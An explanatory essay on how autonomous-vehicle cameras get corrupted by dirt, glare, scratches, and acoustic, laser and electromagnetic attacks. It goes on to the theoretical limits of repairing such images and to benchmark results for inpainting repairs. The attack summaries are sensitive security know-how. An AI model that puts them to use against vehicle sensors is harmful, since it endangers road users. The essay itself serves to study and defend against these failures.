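# Repairing a Corrupted Camera or Relying on Redundant Sensors in Autonomous Driving

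## How a driving camera is read, and how its readings go wrong

A self-driving car uses sensors to work out what surrounds it. Nearly all designs have cameras, and many add lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar, which does the same with radio waves. Cameras are cheap and produce detailed images, and they are the only one of the three that can show the colour of a traffic light or the words on a sign. But mud, low sun, a failing chip or an attacker can easily corrupt the image so that it no longer matches the road.

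Engineers deal with corrupted readings in two broad ways. Single-sensor correction repairs a reading using only present or past data from the same sensor. Sensor redundancy means having more than one sensor that can supply the same information, so that the car can disregard the bad reading. A car can use both, but a repair works only if the camera's data still contain enough information about the scene, while a second sensor helps only if it is unaffected by whatever corrupted the first.

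### A pedestrian at 40 metres

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with a front camera that records 30 frames a second. A pedestrian stands 40 m ahead and 2 m to the side, close enough to step into the car's path. Mud covers part of the lens and hides the pedestrian.

A car with speed v and braking deceleration a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. At 15 m/s with firm braking of 6 m/s², that is 225/12, or about 19 m. The car covers the remaining 21 m in about 1.4 seconds, or 42 frames. Exposure, processing, detection, the decision to brake and the brakes' response must all fit into that time, and the car travels half a metre during every frame of delay. This rate of 30 frames a second is ordinary. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) lists seven commercial driver-assistance cameras that run at between 24 and 60 frames a second.

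The pedestrian also looks very small in the image. One camera on that list, from a Tesla Model 3, delivers images 1,280 pixels wide and 960 high. Assuming a horizontal field of view of 50 degrees, a person 1.7 m tall at 40 m would appear about 58 pixels tall and 17 wide. That is less than a thousandth of the picture, so a modest smear is enough to hide them. But the pedestrian's image moves outward, from about 3 degrees off straight ahead at first to about 6 degrees at the last moment when the car can brake in time, while the mud stays in place.

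### From the lens to the brakes

Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) divide a camera into five parts in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*. The lens gathers light, and the body protects the components inside. The image sensor is a grid of tiny receivers that turn light into electric charge and then into numbers. These receivers register only shades of grey, so a mosaic of red, green and blue filters (the Bayer filter) sits over them, and each pixel records one colour. The image signal processor estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels, then reduces noise, sharpens edges and corrects lens distortion. A cable carries the data onward, either before or after this processing, depending on the design.

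The object detector, usually a neural network, then draws a box around each object and attaches a label and a confidence score. Software discards boxes whose score falls below a threshold. The planner uses the remaining boxes to choose a path, and the controller turns the path into steering and braking. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) stress in *SoK*, a survey of 48 attack studies, that this chain assumes each module receives correct output from the one before it. If the detector misses the pedestrian, the planner receives a description of an empty roadside.

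A fault is an unintended corruption, such as dirt, glare or a broken pixel, while an attack is a corruption someone chose in order to mislead the car. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, defines "fault" more narrowly. As Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, the standard defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can make a component fail, an error as a gap between the measured value and the correct one, and a failure as the end of the intended behaviour. A muddy lens on a working camera is not strictly a fault in that sense and is covered by a second standard, ISO 21448, but Possenti and his co-authors count it as one because it also corrupts the output.

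It is often impossible to tell from a corrupted image whether a fault or an attack caused the damage. Mud on the lens hides a pedestrian only by chance, but an attacker can choose where and when to corrupt the image. A repair method that handles 95 out of 100 random smears may therefore still fail every time on a smear that an attacker chose.

Something in the scene can cause a wrong reading before light reaches the lens. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern tuned to make a detector misread the scene around it. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) studies such patches against traffic-light detectors. The image is accurate, because the patch really is there. A life-size photograph of a person on the side of a bus can cause a similar error unintentionally.

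**On the lens.** During driving, mud splashes, dust and road debris build up on the glass and gradually hide parts of the view, as *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) describes. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) gives a simple model of a soiled image:

I′ = I × (1 − M) + G ∗ (I × M)

Here I is the clean image, M is a mask equal to 1 on covered pixels and 0 elsewhere, and G ∗ means blurring. The first term leaves the uncovered pixels unchanged. The second blurs the covered ones, which suits a film of moisture. Thick mud or sprayed-on paint lets no light through, so the second term then contains no information about the scene.

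A scratch is a subtler attack on the same surface. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studied small scratches that pass for ordinary wear and have no visible effect until a bright, compact light shines through them. A streak then appears near the light, and if the light is another car's headlamp, the streak follows that car from frame to frame. On a public driving dataset, software that estimates distance from a single image placed vehicles up to 32% too close or 36% too far away. With a 36% error, a car 40 m ahead would appear to be about 54 m away, and the 1.4 seconds left for braking would look like 2.4. These maximum errors are for vehicles, not pedestrians. Tests with real scratched covers also produced substantial errors.

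Glare can also corrupt a camera's image, when light bounces between the elements of the lens and leaves coloured spots or a haze. Feldman and colleagues filmed a car through a Tesla's front camera for 15 seconds with emergency lights off and 15 seconds with them on. One standard detector's confidence that it had found the car was 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them on. Flashing lights at a crash site count as a fault, but they would be an attack if someone set them up to blind passing cars. The team ran publicly available detectors, not Tesla's own, so the result does not explain any particular Tesla crash.

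Some cameras have a stabiliser that shifts the lens or the sensor to cancel vibration. When it breaks, the image goes out of focus. *Poltergeist* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) showed that sound can also disturb the stabiliser's motion sensors, so that it compensates for movement that never happened and blurs the view of a stationary camera. The blur made detectors miss objects, report objects that did not exist, or mistake one kind for another. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) adds that a vibrating sensor spends most of the exposure near the two ends of its swing, where it moves slowest, so objects acquire a double edge instead of an even smear.

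Sound can also disrupt a camera that has no stabiliser. Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Giving AI a Headache*, and the detection rate fell by nearly 10% at the worst pitches. This is thin evidence for driving, because they fixed a single model of webcam rigidly to a loudspeaker and pointed it at pictures on a monitor.

Some faults arise in the image sensor. Pixels die, and faulty electronics can draw faint parallel lines across the image. Most sensors in cars also read their rows one after another (a "rolling shutter"), so a light that flickers faster than the frame rate is bright in some rows and dark in others, which produces stripes. An attacker can modulate a light to place such stripes deliberately. *Fool the Stoplight* describes an earlier laser attack of this kind that made a traffic-light recogniser mistake red for green and green for red. The attack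 required synchronising the laser with the camera and tracking the moving car, which is difficult at a real junction.

In many cameras, the image processor merges several exposures taken in quick succession into one frame, using short exposures for the bright parts of the scene and long ones for the dark parts. This works only if the lighting stays steady between exposures, and ordinary LED lamps flicker. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr et al., 2026) disrupted the merging deliberately with pulsed light. On some cameras, the added light made the final picture darker because the merging step could not reconcile the conflicting exposures. In a test with a stationary car and a comma 3X, a device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot, 23.0% of frames showed severe darkening around a traffic cone. The screen stopped showing the planned path and did not show the "blocked" warning.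 The paper leaves open which component was responsible.

A camera's cable can pick up stray radio interference from nearby electronics, which can corrupt the signal without any attack. *GlitchHiker* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) used deliberate interference from at most 30 cm away to put ribbons of false colour across the image. A single ribbon was enough to hide, create or alter an object in up to 98.5% of attempts. Purple stripes of this sort appear when packets of image data are lost. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead reports translucent red, green and blue bands with no lost packets, which suggests that the interference changed the pixel values themselves.

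The attacker's degree of control matters more than how bad the image looks. In *SoK*, a survey of more than 80 studies of electromagnetic interference, Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026) distinguish attacks that disrupt a signal from attacks that control what it becomes. The second kind requires much more precise timing and strength. In the pedestrian example, disruption might put a band of garbage across the person's legs, while control would replace the person with clean, empty pavement, which is far harder to notice.

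In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and concluded that a successful attack on one component does not necessarily harm the vehicle. Software that tracks objects from frame to frame can filter out a brief miss. It can also make an error worse, because it starts tracking a false object that persists for several frames, and the predictor may then extend that track into the car's path and trigger hard braking. In the example, losing one frame uses up only half a metre of a 21 m margin, but losing a full second of frames uses up 15 m. Mud easily lasts that long, but many of the attacks above have never been tested on a moving car to see whether they do. Khan and his co-authors name limited real-world testing as one of the main gaps in the field.

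### Four different jobs

Handling a bad camera involves at least four separate problems, and a method that works well for one may do nothing for the others.

*Detecting* means establishing that something is wrong. Image sensors have some pixels under a light shield, which should read black. In *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026), the software flags the whole frame if any shielded pixel in a row exceeds a threshold. The flag doesn't indicate what the ordinary pixels should have been.

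*Locating* means finding which sensor, or which part of its reading, is bad. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) treats the position and severity of dirt as part of the problem, and notes that human annotators disagree about how badly the same patch is covered. The reference labels are therefore somewhat unreliable.

*Correcting* means supplying the right value, or one close enough to act on. It does not always require the other two. Possenti and colleagues observe that fusion, which combines several sensors' data into one estimate, can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it. The car then drives well for now, with a fault that nobody has looked for.

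The last job is *driving safely without a correction*, in a degraded mode where the car slows down or stops. *Banshee* (2026), which concerns sound attacks on motorised camera mounts, gives a small example. Software compares the motion it infers from the images with the motion the inertial sensors measure, and limits how fast the mount may turn when the two diverge. This lowers the attack's success rate without repairing anything. For the car with the muddy lens, slowing to 10 m/s would cut the stopping distance from 19 m to just over 8 m, whether or not the software detects the pedestrian.

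### Scoring a detector, and scoring a picture

Recall is the share of objects present that the detector finds, TP/(TP + FN). Precision is the share of its reported objects that are really there, TP/(TP + FP). Here TP is the number of correct detections, FN the number of misses and FP the number of false reports. Under the rainbow bands, one small detector's recall fell from 0.719 to 0.513 and its precision from 0.753 to 0.628. Another's recall fell from 0.750 to 0.555, but its precision rose from 0.736 to 0.810 because it reported fewer objects and a larger share of its reports were correct. Higher precision does not help a pedestrian in front of the car if the detector misses them.

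Changing a detector's confidence threshold can trade precision for recall or the reverse, so researchers also summarise performance across thresholds. Average precision is the mean precision at a series of evenly spaced recall levels, 40 of them in KITTI, a widely used driving benchmark. Averaging again over object classes gives the mean average precision, or mAP. A predicted box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box by enough. The required overlap is 70% for cars in KITTI and 50% for scores labelled "mAP@0.5".

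None of these scores measures how misses are distributed over time. Mud covers the same part of the lens from one frame to the next, so one miss is likely to be followed by another. If misses were independent between frames, a detector with a recall of 0.513 would have less than a one in a thousand chance of missing a pedestrian ten frames in a row.

Repair methods are often evaluated with two other scores, PSNR and SSIM, which compare the repaired image with a clean original. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is measured in decibels, and higher is better. For ordinary 8-bit images it equals 10 × log₁₀(255²/MSE), where MSE is the mean squared difference between pixels. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows and equals 1 for identical images. A car on the road has no clean original to compare against, so both scores can only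 be used in laboratory tests.

These scores can also be badly misleading. Suppose a repair erases the pedestrian, with an error of 100 grey levels on each of those 58 × 17 pixels, but reproduces the rest of the frame perfectly. Its PSNR would be about 39 decibels, a good result by the standards of most papers on image repair. In a milder but real case, Feldman's team found that flare-removal software raised PSNR and SSIM but did not significantly improve the detection of cars.

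## When a corrupted image still holds the scene

Let x be the picture that a sound camera would have taken, as a list of pixel values. The picture that reaches the car's software is

y = A x + n

where A is whatever the corruption does to x, and n is noise, the small random error in every pixel. Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, start from the same equation for medical scanners and microscopes, and much of the theory of image repair comes from those fields. Single-sensor correction means computing an estimate of x from y. Whether that can work depends on A, on the noise, and on which scenes are possible.

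### Two scenes with one reading

If a scene with the pedestrian at 40 m and a scene with an empty roadside both give the same reading y through the mud, any program that works from y alone must treat them alike, so it will be wrong in at least one of them. Using a larger network doesn't change this. A corruption therefore defeats single-sensor correction if it produces the same reading for two possible scenes that call for different driving.

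Many corruptions hide details the car doesn't need, such as the grain of the asphalt, so the test is whether the image still holds the information needed for driving, not every pixel detail. In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) state a similar limit in terms of actions. They prove that the amount of task-relevant information from a sensor caps the expected reward of any controller. One of their examples is a robot that avoids obstacles using a noisy depth sensor.

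Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, calculate a lower limit on the worst error of any reconstruction method. They find the two possible scenes that differ most while producing the same sensor reading. The limit is half the distance between them. If a covered patch could have a brightness of either 60 or 160, guessing 110 minimizes the worst error but is still wrong by 50 in both cases. Averaging the distance over the whole frame would hide the loss of a pedestrian, as PSNR does, so they measure it within a chosen region of the image.

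Because of noise, each scene produces a distribution of readings, and the distributions for two scenes may overlap. If the two scenes are equally likely, the best rule picks the right one with probability 1/2 + d/2, where d is the total variation distance between the distributions. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

This gives four classes of corruption:

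- A *reversible* corruption gives every scene its own reading, well apart from the others.
- A *noise-amplifying* corruption keeps the readings distinct but squeezes them together, so that undoing it magnifies the noise.
- An *erasing* corruption gives many scenes the same reading, in a place that software can recognise as lost.
- A *replacing* corruption puts false content there that looks like a possible scene.

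A single smear can belong to more than one class, with a thin film at its edge and solid mud in the middle.

### Blur and translucent film

Suppose a blur gives each pixel 3/4 of its own value plus 1/4 of its left neighbour's. A row of pixels with values 100, 100, 180, 100 becomes 100, 100, 160, 120, if the pixel before the row is also 100. Working from left to right, software can recover each original value xᵢ from the blurred value yᵢ with xᵢ = (4yᵢ − xᵢ₋₁)/3. The third pixel is (640 − 100)/3 = 180 and the fourth is (480 − 180)/3 = 100.

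The finest detail an image can hold is a row that alternates from pixel to pixel, such as 80, 120, 80, 120. The same blur turns it into 90, 110, 90, 110, which halves the contrast. Undoing the blur restores the contrast by doubling it, but also doubles any noise that alternates in the same way. Ordinary random noise grows by a factor of about 1.4.

With weights of 1/2 and 1/2, the alternating row becomes 100, 100, 100, 100. A flat grey row of 100 gives the same output, so no formula can recover which row was in front of the camera. The patterns that A reduces to zero make up its null space, or kernel. A pedestrian is too large to vanish in a two-pixel blur. But a sideways blur 34 pixels long would turn an endless row of people, each 17 pixels wide and 17 pixels apart, into flat grey. A single person would still show up as a smear about 50 pixels wide, with at most half the original contrast.

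There is no sharp line between a corruption that erases detail and one whose repair amplifies noise. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the alternating row keeps 2% of its contrast, so in theory software can restore it by multiplying the contrast by 50. But the swing of 20 brightness levels either way has shrunk to 0.4, and rounding to whole levels removes it. Such a corruption is called ill-conditioned. Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues, in *To Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question*, find that neural networks face a trade-off between accuracy and stability on such problems, even when there are enough measurements to determine every unknown.

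A translucent film that passes a fraction a of the light produces the image y = ax + n, where x is the clean image and n is the sensor noise. Dividing by a recovers x + n/a, so the noise grows by a factor of 1/a. It doubles at a = 0.5 and grows twentyfold at a = 0.05, where noise of 2 grey levels becomes 40. Rounding adds further error, because at a = 0.05 the scene's 256 brightness levels have to fit into about 13.

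Large objects can still be detected through such a film. If the pedestrian's coat is 40 levels darker than the background, the film might reduce that difference to 2 levels. With a noise of 2 levels, classifying a single pixel as coat or background would be right only about 69% of the time. Averaging the pedestrian's 986 pixels cuts the noise to about 0.06 of a level, so the difference becomes clear. Small details have fewer pixels to average, so they disappear first. Treibitz and Schechner's *Recovery Limits in Pointwise Degradation* derives a cutoff of this sort for haze and similar effects, with noise making any finer detail unrecoverable. My figures would be too optimistic for real dirt, however, because it is patchy and its pattern can resemble a person.

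All of this assumes that A is known, but the software usually has to estimate it. This is hard in haze, for example, where the reading in each colour channel is y = t x + (1 − t) v. Here v is the colour of the haze and t is the share of light that gets through. Even if v is known, each pixel gives three equations with four unknowns, t and the three channel values of x, so a dull grey patch could be a white van behind thick haze or a grey van behind thin haze.

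Some corruptions erase part of an image and distort another part in a way that can be reversed. In *Anti-ESIA*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) simulated radio interference that makes a camera lose rows of pixels. The rows after a gap move up, so the software matches their pixels to the wrong colours of the Bayer filter, which produces coloured strips. The lost rows cannot be recovered, but the pixels in the strips keep their correct values, so a program that could work out which rows were missing could assign those pixels the right colours. In this simulation, the strips caused about 74% of the drop in an image classifier's accuracy on 495 photographs, so most of the drop came from damage that software could in principle undo.

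### Glare, mud and false content

Glare adds light, and a pixel in an 8-bit image cannot go above 255. A pedestrian might have brightness 60 against a road at 140. Glare of 100 raises them to 160 and 240, and software that can estimate the glare can subtract it. Glare of 150 gives 210 and 255, so the road's true brightness is lost, but the pedestrian remains visible as a darker shape. Glare of 220 brings both to 255, so the road looks the same with or without the pedestrian. No calculation can then separate them in that frame, though a shorter exposure might in the next.

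Solid mud blocks all the light from whatever is behind it, so scenes that differ only there produce the same image. If the software recognises the mud or the saturated pixels, it can treat the affected pixels as an erasure, meaning data known to be missing, and the car can at least slow down.

Replaced content gives no such warning. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a street into which an attack has inserted a false white car, and with a traffic light whose colour has changed. Their own rainbow bands are milder, because they are translucent. With a convincing false car, a corrupted camera in one scene gives the same reading as a sound camera in another. That reading alone cannot reveal that anything is wrong, let alone what the false car covers. (The difference between an erasure and an unknown error also affects how many further sensors a correction needs.)

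### What a prior puts behind the mud

Repair programs do fill in erased regions, often convincingly. They rely on a prior, an assumption about which scenes are likely before the reading arrives. Bayes' rule combines the two:

p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y)

Here p(x) is the prior and p(y | x) is the probability that scene x would produce the reading y. The reading would be the same whatever was behind solid mud, so p(y | x) is equal for every possible way of filling in the hidden area. What gets filled in therefore depends entirely on the prior and the visible surroundings.

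Suppose a pedestrian stands behind the spot in 1 frame out of 500, and nothing in the rest of the image gives them away. A program can output the likeliest image, the average of all possible images weighted by probability, or one image drawn at random according to those probabilities. Over a million frames, 2,000 of which contain a hidden pedestrian, the expected results are:

| Output | Real pedestrians shown | False pedestrians shown | Frames wrong |
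|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest image | 0 | 0 | 2,000 (0.2%) |
| Average image | 0 | 0 | 2,000 (0.2%) |
| Random draw | 4 | 1,996 | 3,992 (0.4%) |

Restoring each frame to its most likely image is right 99.8% of the time but removes every pedestrian. Averaging the possible images, weighted by their probability, leaves a trace of the pedestrians, but it reduces a contrast of 100 grey levels to 0.2, which disappears when pixel values are rounded. Choosing a possible image at random for each frame shows some pedestrians, but almost all of them appear in the wrong frames.

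Partial evidence may not be enough to change this. The odds against a pedestrian start at 499 to 1, so the most likely image will include one only if the reading is more than 499 times as probable with a pedestrian as without. Blau and Michaeli (2017) saw the same effect with handwritten digits in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*. They mixed in blank images so that about one in eleven was blank, then added noise and estimated the most likely original for each noisy image. As the noise increased, more of the estimates were blank.

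Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) found the same bias in a test with cats and dogs, reported in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*. They used PULSE, a program that turns very coarse images into sharp ones, with a prior learned from images that were 80% dogs and 20% cats. It rebuilt 80% of the cats as dogs, but only 2% of the dogs as cats. When cats were the majority, the bias reversed. Random draws still produced errors, but roughly as many in one direction as in the other, which is fairer.

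Outputting the most likely image makes sense only if all mistakes are equally bad. With a 1-in-500 chance of a pedestrian, slowing down is worthwhile if hitting someone is more than about 500 times as bad as slowing for nothing, and it surely is. The planner needs the probability of a pedestrian to make that decision, and a clean image of empty pavement doesn't provide it.

### False details and realistic pictures

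Researchers use the word "hallucination" for a false detail that a repair adds to an image. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) restricts the word to content that looks meaningful, comes from the repair method and is not supported by the measurement. This definition excludes leftover blur but includes clean pavement painted over a hidden pedestrian.

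An obvious safeguard is to apply the corruption A to the repaired picture and compare the result with the camera's reading y. *HalluGen* (2025) points out that this catches only false details that contradict the reading. Catching false details that agree with it requires the true image or outside knowledge. If solid mud covers part of the lens, a repair that shows a pedestrian there and one that shows bare pavement both pass, because the mud hides the difference. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (2020) makes the same distinction for medical scans, where a consistency check can correct errors in the part of the image that the data determine, but not errors in the null space, which the prior fills in.

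Training a network to recover hidden details does not get around this. Gottschling's team proves that if a method correctly restores a detail that leaves almost no trace in the reading, it will also add that detail to an image that lacks it. They trained a network to reconstruct a brain scan containing an artificial Mickey Mouse figure from 20% of the usual measurements. The network then added the figure to scans that did not contain it. By the same logic, a repair program that reliably restored pedestrians hidden behind solid mud would also add pedestrians to images of empty pavement.

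Iagaru and colleagues extend the result to corruptions that are not simple multiplications, such as clipping. The limit applies to any method that returns only a narrow range of answers consistent with the reading, whether it uses Bayesian statistics or a modern image generator. For some scene, such a method will add false details of up to half the distance between the possible scenes. Adding noise during training does not prevent this. A method can avoid these errors by returning a range of answers as wide as the real uncertainty, but the car then has a list of possible scenes instead of a single corrected image.

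An image can also look good while containing false details. Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical study of accelerated brain scans in which 94.5% of the reconstructed sequences had good or fair image quality, but 84.8% contained new artefacts.

Blau and Michaeli prove that when a corruption is not invertible, a repair method close to the best achievable combination of realism and accuracy can improve one only by worsening the other, whichever measure of error is used. They measure realism by how closely the repaired images, taken together, match the statistics of real ones, and accuracy by the average error against the true image. For squared error, perfect realism can always be achieved with at most twice the minimum error, a loss of 3 decibels of PSNR. Drawing at random from the possible images exactly doubles the error. The theory is still in use, and *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception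 Theory* (2026) describes its extension to image compression.

Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, prove a related result about uncertainty. They define the inherent uncertainty of a repair problem as

U = (1/2πe) · e^(2h/d)

where h is the entropy of the scene given the reading, a measure of how widely the possible scenes spread, and d is the number of values to recover. U is zero if the corruption is invertible. Otherwise no method can go below it, and perfect realism at least doubles it. For a car this is a reason to distrust repairs that aim at realism, since a sharp, natural-looking patch of pavement gives the object detector no hint that a program invented it.

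### Can a strong enough prior recover what is lost?

One might object that real scenes are only a tiny fraction of all possible pixel patterns, and that a network trained on enough driving could learn which patterns occur. If two patterns produce the same reading, the ambiguity would then be harmless as long as only one of them ever appears on a road.

This is partly right, and digit experiments by Iagaru and colleagues are good evidence for it. They shrank images from 28 × 28 pixels to 12 × 12, so their network had to recover 784 values from 144. Without noise, it restored the first 100 test images almost perfectly, and it could even restore 1s, 3s and 4s, which the team had removed from the training set. This was possible because no two digits in the collection had exactly the same shrunken image, so each shrunken image still determined the original. With added noise, different digits could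 produce the same shrunken image, and networks trained with the noise began to produce false digits, such as a 9 in place of a 4.

On the road, a prior can likewise continue a lane marking behind a small spot of mud or complete a car from its visible half. But a roadside is an ordinary scene with or without a pedestrian. More training data can improve the estimated 1 in 500 chance of a pedestrian, perhaps to 1 in 50 near a school and 1 in 5,000 on a motorway, but it cannot show whether one was there in this frame.

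Clues elsewhere in the image, such as a shadow or a ball rolling into the road, can help because the scenes with and without a pedestrian then no longer give the same reading. But a clue that is ten times as likely with a pedestrian as without one raises a 1 in 500 chance of a pedestrian to only about 2%, so the most likely image still shows no pedestrian.

A learned prior also reflects its training set. *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues, 2024) found that programs trained on faces with the racial imbalance of common datasets failed to reconstruct people from minority groups. A program trained on driving images may do just as badly with someone in a wheelchair or an unusual costume.

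Attacks weaken the objection further, because the figure of 1 in 500 holds only for mud that lands by chance. If an attacker times the corruption to hide a pedestrian, the prior is wrong in every frame where the pedestrian is hidden. Gottschling and colleagues also show that a method that restores two scenes with nearly identical readings must be unstable, so a tiny change in the reading can switch its output from one scene to the other.

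A reading that distinguishes the two scenes does help, and it can come from another sensor or from the same camera. The pedestrian's image drifts outward past the mud as the car approaches, so an earlier or later frame may show the person hidden in the current frame.

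## Repairing the image from the camera's own frames

The simplest repairs use only the current frame and fill the damaged pixels from their surroundings. Other methods copy the missing part from an earlier frame, or leave the image alone and predict where the objects in it have moved. Nearly all need a mask that marks the bad pixels, and many experiments assume that the software has one. That assumption is fairly reasonable for mud or raindrops, but an adversarial patch is harder to mask because the software must first detect that something is wrong.

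### Filling a hole from its surroundings

A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the pixels around it. For example, a 3 × 3 window on grey asphalt might contain the values 97, 98, 99, 100, 100, 101 and 102, plus two black specks with the value 0. The middle value is 99, so the specks disappear. With five specks, the middle value is 0 and the filter turns the centre pixel black. The filter also removes thin real details, such as a distant pole one pixel wide.

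Kang and colleagues used the same operation to fill in rows of pixels lost to radio interference. Their program gives each lost pixel the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. When a single row is missing, each lost pixel has six real neighbours in the rows above and below, but when three adjacent rows are missing, pixels in the middle row have none. The team tested the repair on ordinary photographs, rather than road scenes with a person 58 pixels tall, and removed between 10% and 50% of the rows at random. At 10%, about one lost row in a hundred has also lost both of its neighbours, but at 50% it is one in four. The repair recovered some of an image classifier's accuracy at moderate losses, and less as more rows disappeared.

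Larger holes require inpainting, which fills a region so that it blends in with the rest of the image. *Towards Real-Time Video*, a thesis from TU Wien, defines success as a result that a human observer can't tell has been manipulated. This standard suits the restoration of old films but not driving, which depends on what was actually in the missing region.

Two classical methods often serve as baselines. Telea's method starts at the edge of the hole and works inwards. It gives each pixel a weighted average of the known pixels nearby, adjusted for how the brightness changes there, and then treats that pixel as known. The Navier–Stokes method uses fluid-flow equations to continue lines of equal brightness into the hole, so that a kerb interrupted by the hole is joined across it. Both suit scratches and small droplets. If the hole covers a whole pedestrian, its edge contains only road and pavement,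 and the methods fill it with a smooth blend of the two.

LaMa, a neural network from 2022, was trained to fill in large blanked-out parts of photographs. An ordinary convolutional layer combines only nearby pixels, so information must pass through many layers to get from the edge of a big hole to its middle. LaMa also has layers that work on the image's spatial frequencies, each of which depends on the whole picture. This helps it continue a repeating pattern, such as a railing, across a wide gap.

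Diffusion models learn to remove noise from pictures in small steps. To fill a hole in an image, they start with random noise there and remove it, guided by the visible part of the image and sometimes by a text description. Different starting noise gives a different result, so the same hole might contain a parked car on one run and an empty road on the next.

Real dirt often needs more than one of these methods. *Seeing through Unclear Glass* (2025) uses deblurring where dirt partly blocks the view and inpainting where it blocks the view completely. Its dataset pairs clean photographs with real ones taken through dirt, raindrops, muddy water and particles. The network adapts to each new photograph before repairing it.

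### How much a detector recovers

*REVIVE* (Choudhry and Das, 2026) tested most of these methods on the same driving images. It used 5,000 frames from BDD100K, a large driving dataset, and covered 10 to 30% of each with synthetic marks. The marks came in five patterns: scattered specks, a square in the centre, a band from the top, a band from the bottom, and squares at varying positions. The marks represent spray paint, stickers, mud and other things a vandal might put on a lens.

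Their system first detects whether something is blocking the lens (97% accuracy) and identifies the pattern of the blockage (99%). Another network then marks the covered pixels. Its masks overlapped the true ones by more than 88% for solid patterns and 82% for specks. The system repairs specks with a median filter and solid patterns with Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model. A captioning program writes the model's text prompt by describing the visible scene. If a clean reference frame is available, the system can copy pixels from it instead.

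For the detection test, Choudhry and Das used 500 pairs of clean and covered frames, 100 for each pattern, and a standard detector, YOLOv8l. They treated the detector's results on the clean frames as ground truth, so they didn't count objects it missed there. The last column shows how far the example car travels at 15 m/s during processing.

| Repair | SSIM | PSNR (dB) | Recall | False reports | Time | Distance travelled |
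|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.727 | 20.1 | 0.588 | 193 | – | – |
| Median filter | 0.660 | 19.2 | 0.214 | 520 | 0.26 ms | 0.4 cm |
| Telea | 0.849 | 26.0 | 0.607 | 182 | 8.5 ms | 13 cm |
| Navier–Stokes | 0.848 | 26.0 | 0.606 | 169 | 8.4 ms | 13 cm |
| LaMa | 0.845 | 26.4 | 0.667 | 124 | 170 ms | 2.6 m |
| Stable Diffusion (400 solid patterns only) | 0.731 | 18.9 | 0.339 | 566 | 8.6 s | 129 m |
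| Copy from aligned clean frame | 0.988 | 52.8 | 0.967 | 49 | 0.76 ms | 1 cm |

The marks made the detector miss 949 of 2,295 objects. LaMa, the best method that used only the covered frame, reduced the misses by 182, or about a fifth. Telea's method reduced them by 67 and Navier–Stokes by 62, while the median filter and Stable Diffusion made detection worse. With Stable Diffusion, the detector made 566 false reports in 400 frames, compared with 193 in 500 frames without repair. In one scene with squares at varying positions, the detector found 14 objects in the clean frame and 17 in the frame repaired by Stable Diffusion.

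Telea's method raised PSNR by 6 decibels but recall by only 0.019. PSNR can rise this much even if the repair restores no objects. Suppose a black mark covers scenery with an average brightness of 120 and a standard deviation of 40. The mean squared error inside the mark is 120² + 40² = 16,000. Painting the mark a flat grey of 120 cuts the error to 1,600, which raises PSNR by 10 decibels, yet the patch still contains no objects. Most of the original error came from the mark being black, while the detector relies on the smaller variations that outline a person. SSIM has a similar weakness when averaged over a whole frame. *HalluGen* notes that learned measures of visual quality also combine errors across the image and miss small, isolated false details.

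The synthetic marks may have made parts of the repair task too easy and other parts too hard. Choudhry and Das acknowledge that wet paint, smeared mud and translucent film have different textures and edges. *Occluded nuScenes* points out that mist or humidity on a real lens can form a thin translucent layer that leaves some of the scene visible. Real examples are hard to find, and *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* names the shortage of data as an obstacle for every approach to dirty lenses.

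As a partial check, Choudhry and Das copied the shapes of 75 real windscreen marks onto clean driving frames. Recall with the marks was 0.790, so they did less harm than the synthetic patterns. LaMa raised F1, which combines precision and recall, from 0.700 to 0.836, and Telea's method raised it to 0.828. I would not rely on these F1 figures, because the reported F1 without repair in the main test is 0.815, higher than both the average precision of 0.790 and the average recall of 0.588. That is impossible if all three averages cover the same images.

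The processing times come from an Apple computer. Dedicated car hardware would probably be faster, but Stable Diffusion is still far too slow. While it repaired one frame, the example car would travel 129 m and end up 89 m past the pedestrian. Choudhry and Das therefore leave it out of the real-time system. The car would travel 2.6 m while LaMa repaired a frame, which fits within the 21 m it has before it must brake, but it needs a new image every half metre. With one of the fast repairs, the system adds 22.7 ms per frame to the detector's 145 ms on the same computer, and the car travels about a third of a metre in that added time.

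### Copying from an earlier frame

Choudhry and Das got the recall of 0.967 in the table's last row by copying the hidden pixels from the original image, before they had added the marks, so the match was perfect. A real car has only frames from other moments. When they used clean frames from unrelated scenes instead, recall was 0.586, about the same as with no repair.

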